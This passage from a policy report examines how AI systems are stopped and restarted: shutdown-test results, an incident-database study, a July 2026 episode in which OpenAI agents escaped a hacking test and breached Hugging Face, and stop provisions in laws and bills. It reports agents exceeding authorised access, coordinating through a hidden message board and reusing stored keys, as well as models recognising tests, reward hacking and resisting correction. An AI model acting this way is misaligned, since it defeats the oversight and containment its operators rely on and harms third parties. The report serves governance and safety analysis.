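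Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 either that its situation was real or that it was simulated. It took harmful actions in 21.25 per cent of the "real" cases and 18.75 per cent of the "simulated" ones. That is a difference of only ten cases out of 400, which could easily be due to chance.

Biyani and colleagues used recordings of real work partly to make their tests harder to recognize. They asked two other models to estimate the probability that each recording was a test. The estimates for the developers' sessions averaged 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it, so the request itself was a strong clue. The two sets of test tasks averaged more than 0.9, but recordings of real use in a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the models often mistook real work for a test.

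Developers' own reports have the same problem. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell tests from real use, even when it doesn't say so. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorized target in a test the company built after the Hugging Face incident, while GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond it 48 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement, but the test measured a related problem rather than shutdown. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

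A company can collect better evidence from its own agents by recording every genuine stop and checking what the agent did next. About 300 stops without a failure would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. A company that rarely stops its agents would have to interrupt them on purpose, preferably during real work that is safe to abandon.

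## Incidents and written rules: who stops AI systems, and who may restart them

In real incidents, unlike in shutdown experiments, often nobody tries to stop the AI system. Perez studied about 1,400 reported cases of harm involving AI and found that nothing halted the system in four out of five of the cases where AI was central.

### What stopped harmful AI systems

Perez took the cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. The cases date from 2003 to 2026 and range from fatal car crashes to deepfakes. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately read every case and answered whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and, if nothing did, whether anyone could have. Perez resolved the models' disagreements under a fixed procedure and excluded 187 cases in which AI was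 only incidental, leaving 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Cases |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| The company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off built into the system | 32 |

Built-in cut-offs, the closest thing here to an automatic safety stop, made up 13 per cent of the 241 stops. Institutions were responsible for the rest. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after it began posting racist messages, and in 2022 a Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro.

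It can be hard to say what counts as a stop. Perez counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Perez doesn't count it as a stop when a shopping mall took its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a small child, because the harm was already over, though the same could be said of the Uber crash.

The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60 per cent. Perez also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. It was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second, which implies that the models would have agreed by chance in about 63 and 41 per cent of cases. The answers about feasibility are therefore much less reliable than the raw figure suggests. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed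 and changed the answers in five, so two models from different companies can make the same mistake.

A larger problem is how the cases were selected. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the database relies on public media reports and so probably misses many incidents. Like lockout accident records, the database mostly leaves out stops that worked. The 80 per cent figure therefore describes publicly reported harms, not the probability that a dangerous AI system will keep running.

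### Missing authority and missing means

In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system and didn't, as at the Davis station escalator. In the other 632, a stop was possible but nobody had put one in place. The models classified no case as impossible to stop even in principle, but they defined "possible" loosely. They counted a stop as possible in a 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky, although the technology to prevent the crash did not yet exist.

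According to Perez, 506 of the 632 cases lacked the legal or institutional authority to use a means that already existed, and the other 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. It influenced bail and sentencing decisions for years while critics documented its inaccuracy and racial bias, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

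This result depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez treated deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, because victims lacked a remedy that worked across borders. Someone who thinks the main obstacle is the lack of software that can reliably screen such content would call many of these cases technical. If all 236 information harms in the "authority" group were reclassified as technical, an extreme assumption, the share of cases lacking authority would fall from 80 to 43 per cent.

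The technical means to stop an agentic system were missing in 30 of 35 cases. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, and only six involved software agents. Six cases are far too few to show what software agents usually lack, so the figure is weak support for spending more on off-switches for them.

Agentic systems were also stopped more often than tools that only return an answer, in 32 per cent of cases compared with 18 per cent. Institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or the machines may be more dangerous, but the data can't show which. Resistance to a stop appeared in just two cases. In one, a driverless Cruise taxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

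### How OpenAI and Hugging Face stopped the July attack

The database snapshot dates from May 2026, so it does not include the best-documented case of stopping AI agents. In that case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July while trying to solve a test of their hacking ability. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. OpenAI gives the dates in its technical report on the incident.

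| Date in 2026 | What someone noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a file server as a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning of the research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
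| 5 July | The server had crashed, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder | Hugging Face contained the attack |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |
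| 20 July | The two companies found the same stolen credentials in their investigations | OpenAI blocked the test from starting again and cut network access |

Hugging Face therefore stopped the attack before OpenAI, which owned the agents, knew about it. Hugging Face could only protect its own systems, because it did not know whose agents they were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and that OpenAI publicly named its own models on 21 July. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. It realised that its own agents were responsible on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended. In the meantime, the agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure.

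OpenAI's response on 5 July looked a lot like a lockout. Staff isolated the server, preserved its storage for investigators, revoked the credentials, and then built a new server without the weakness they had found. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. About 35 hours later, agents got through by another route. In lockout terms, OpenAI had isolated the energy source it knew about and restarted the machine before finding the others. Its incident response leaders did not yet understand how significant the agents' message board was.

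Earlier agents had also left key material in the server's storage, which was something like stored energy in a machine. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found it and used it to give themselves new administrator access. Deleting the old administrator accounts would not have prevented this, because anyone with the key could create a new one.

The list of running copies was also incomplete. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down, but on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of the model), which had been carrying little traffic. Other companies could probably also overlook a running copy of their own model on their own computers, even during an emergency investigation.

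### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI has since expanded a system that monitors models' written reasoning and actions. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page someone day or night. If responders cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

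The new rule reverses the default. The staff on call on 27 June traced the suspicious scanning to a real test but saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would probably have had to pause it, because the alert was not a false alarm.

The two half-hours can add up to an hour, which is a long time for agents that work this fast. On 11 July, the agents uploaded their first successful step against Hugging Face's production systems, and the company's live credentials appeared on their message board only 29 minutes later. The rule would therefore have helped only if the monitor had caught the preparations. OpenAI says its current system would have caught them and paged staff more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but an attack one has already studied is much easier to catch than a new one.

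False alarms could weaken the rule because responders may get used to them, as the operators at La Porte did. A responder who has cleared 50 harmless alerts may clear a real one after a minute's thought, and nobody would learn of the mistake unless harm followed. OpenAI could check for such mistakes by having a second team review a sample of cleared alerts.

OpenAI is also working on software that would end a test if the people it pages don't answer quickly. Like the Metropolitan Railway's rule for drivers, it would treat silence as a danger signal. Another planned tool would halt tests across the company by type of workload, agent or task, so responders could choose how much to stop without first finding each running test by hand.

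### Who holds the key to a paused model

On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the attack, along with models derived from it. It moved the saved versions of the model family into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps are about as close to a lockout as a company can get with model weights.

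In a factory, the worker inside the machine keeps the key to the lock, but here OpenAI decides what to restart. Hugging Face, which had already been harmed once, has no formal say. OpenAI says it will decide on each workload separately, with restrictions on the environment, network access and prompts, and with monitoring and review. It also plans to clarify who may approve a restoration. An internal group of safety leaders advises management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety.

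There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, since OpenAI knows its models and computers better than any outsider, and Perez notes that regulators are only beginning to develop the ability to evaluate models. But OpenAI also loses out with every extra week of waiting, while other companies bear much of the risk of restarting too early. Its decision to resume hacking tests on 7 July shows the danger of leaving that judgement to one party. An outside reviewer might also have missed the second route, but would have had no deadline to meet.

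OpenAI's next pause was narrower. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, while development continued. Tying the restart to specific controls is better than picking a date, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

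Perez also describes two pauses at Anthropic. In February, the company rolled back the training of its model Mythos Preview after finding reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. In April, it froze its reinforcement learning environments. Anthropic disclosed neither pause until August, so until then nobody outside the company knew to ask what it had fixed before resuming.

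Anthropic's written policy considers three scenarios for what its competitors are doing, and commits the company to delay development "as needed" in two of them. Whether a delay continues can therefore depend partly on other companies, whereas a mechanic's padlock stays on regardless of what the employer's competitors do.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and agreeing on capability "checkpoints". Companies would not develop models past a checkpoint until they had met stated conditions. Evaluators who could refuse a restart would resemble a second worker with a padlock on the lockbox, while evaluators who could only watch and report would be closer to a warning tag.

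### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

Aviation regulators can ground an aircraft model and decide when it may fly again. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board, China grounded the model on 11 March 2019 and the European regulator followed the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) acted on 13 March, the last of the main regulators to do so. It barred further flights at once but let aircraft already in the air land as planned. Like a category 1 stop, the order allowed a controlled shutdown because an immediate one would have been the most dangerous option.

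Perez stresses that the FAA acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. The investigation then found that flight-control software had interacted badly with a sensor and with the pilots, and that the certification process had not prevented it. Because the problem was larger than one faulty part, the remedy included new software, new pilot training and a fresh regulatory review.

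The FAA lifted the ban on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. It issued a directive listing the corrections that every aircraft had to receive "before further flight". The original order had set no date for the return. The return depended on evidence that the danger had been removed, not on finishing the accident investigation.

A fixed date is a poor substitute for such conditions. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, partly because the order treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government issued a second order to the same effect, but the dispute shows that a stop without specific findings is open to legal challenge.

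The 737 MAX's return to service is an imperfect model for restarting AI systems. The FAA could write a list of corrections because engineers had found what was wrong, and a mechanic could check each aircraft against that list. If an agent breaks out of a test because of a tendency it acquired in training, there may be no single part to replace. A regulator could require tests of the retrained model, but passing them would be weak evidence if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. The regulator could more easily require stronger containment, such as network isolation that holds up against outside attackers. OpenAI's terms for re-enabling its models are mostly containment requirements.

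An independent key-holder must also be competent. The FAA had certified the 737 MAX before the crashes. Giving the restart decision to a regulator removes the company's conflict of interest but does not guarantee that the regulator will understand the fault.

The nearest AI precedent is the staged return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their withdrawal in June 2026, but no published rule had set the conditions for that return in advance.

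### Stop duties in force

Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese regulations, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law. Only the European law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws target a running AI system. The others mostly suspend a service or a licence to use it. In California, for example, a company that removes the labelling function from a licensed AI system loses its licence, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

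Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the "stop button" clause, requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a means of interrupting it. A company using the system must suspend that use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, and must inform the provider and the authorities. Regulators can have a product withdrawn or disabled, but they have no power to use the stop button themselves. The Act does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

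The law's reporting deadlines are also longer than the whole attack on Hugging Face, which took three days. A provider generally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died.

On paper, South Korea's law allows a faster stop. The head of any central government agency may demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or health, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the law doesn't specify which agency should act or which company should carry out the stop. Vietnam assigns the duties more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can order a suspension, a recall or a reassessment. A reassessment could be used to decide whether to restart the system, if the rules specified what it had to show.

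California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain cases in which a model deceives them to escape their controls. If people are in imminent danger, the report must reach an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the authority any power to stop the model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI commit the companies to delaying or withholding models in some circumstances. According to Perez, none of the three policies sets out how to stop a model that is already running. The incident rules OpenAI wrote after July go further on this than its main safety framework.

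### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. They would have to be able to stop the model from answering, block some or all users, and shut the system down. The government would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving its users to an earlier version, and would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

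After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to act. The company would then have to preserve the model weights and records, warn operators and users, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The government would check compliance through an audit, an inspection or data from the system. Appealing would not suspend the order, and defying it could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

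| Lockout element | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act | 737 MAX grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working means of stopping | High-risk systems must have one | The largest developers must have one | Airlines can leave the aircraft parked |
| Notice to those affected | The company using the system tells the provider and the authorities | The developer tells operators and users | The order addressed American operators directly |
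| Verification | No duty to confirm the stop | Confirmation by the company and a government check | A grounded aircraft is easy to see |
| An outsider who can keep it off | Regulators, through withdrawal or recall | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The FAA |
| Conditions for restarting | None | None | Listed corrections to every aircraft |

The bill's verification rule is its best feature, and most of the laws in force lack one. Preserving the weights is sensible too, because investigators need them. But the weights could also be used to restart the model, so the bill should specify how the company must store them and who may have access. OpenAI's restricted storage and new encryption keys would be a good starting point.

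It is doubtful whether the bill would have covered the July attack. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents escaped. The sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed the attack, which may explain why it doesn't address this situation. The bill's emergency power also applies only after the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred, so it offers little help with a warning like the one on 27 June.

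Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, and it went to a House subcommittee. Lieu called for Congress to pass it before the end of 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). It had not become law by early October, when Perez completed the survey. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

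The bill contains no procedure for lifting an order, apart from the company's appeal. A company could remain shut down without knowing what it had to fix, or return to service because officials had lost interest. Perez proposes that every emergency order should state its reasons, expire after a short period unless the government shows again that it is necessary, and specify the conditions for restarting and who may certify that they have been met. The expiry date protects companies from a forgotten order, but it is the weakest part of the proposal by lockout standards. A padlock stays locked even if the mechanic is late, and an order on a dangerous model should likewise stay in force if an agency misses a deadline.
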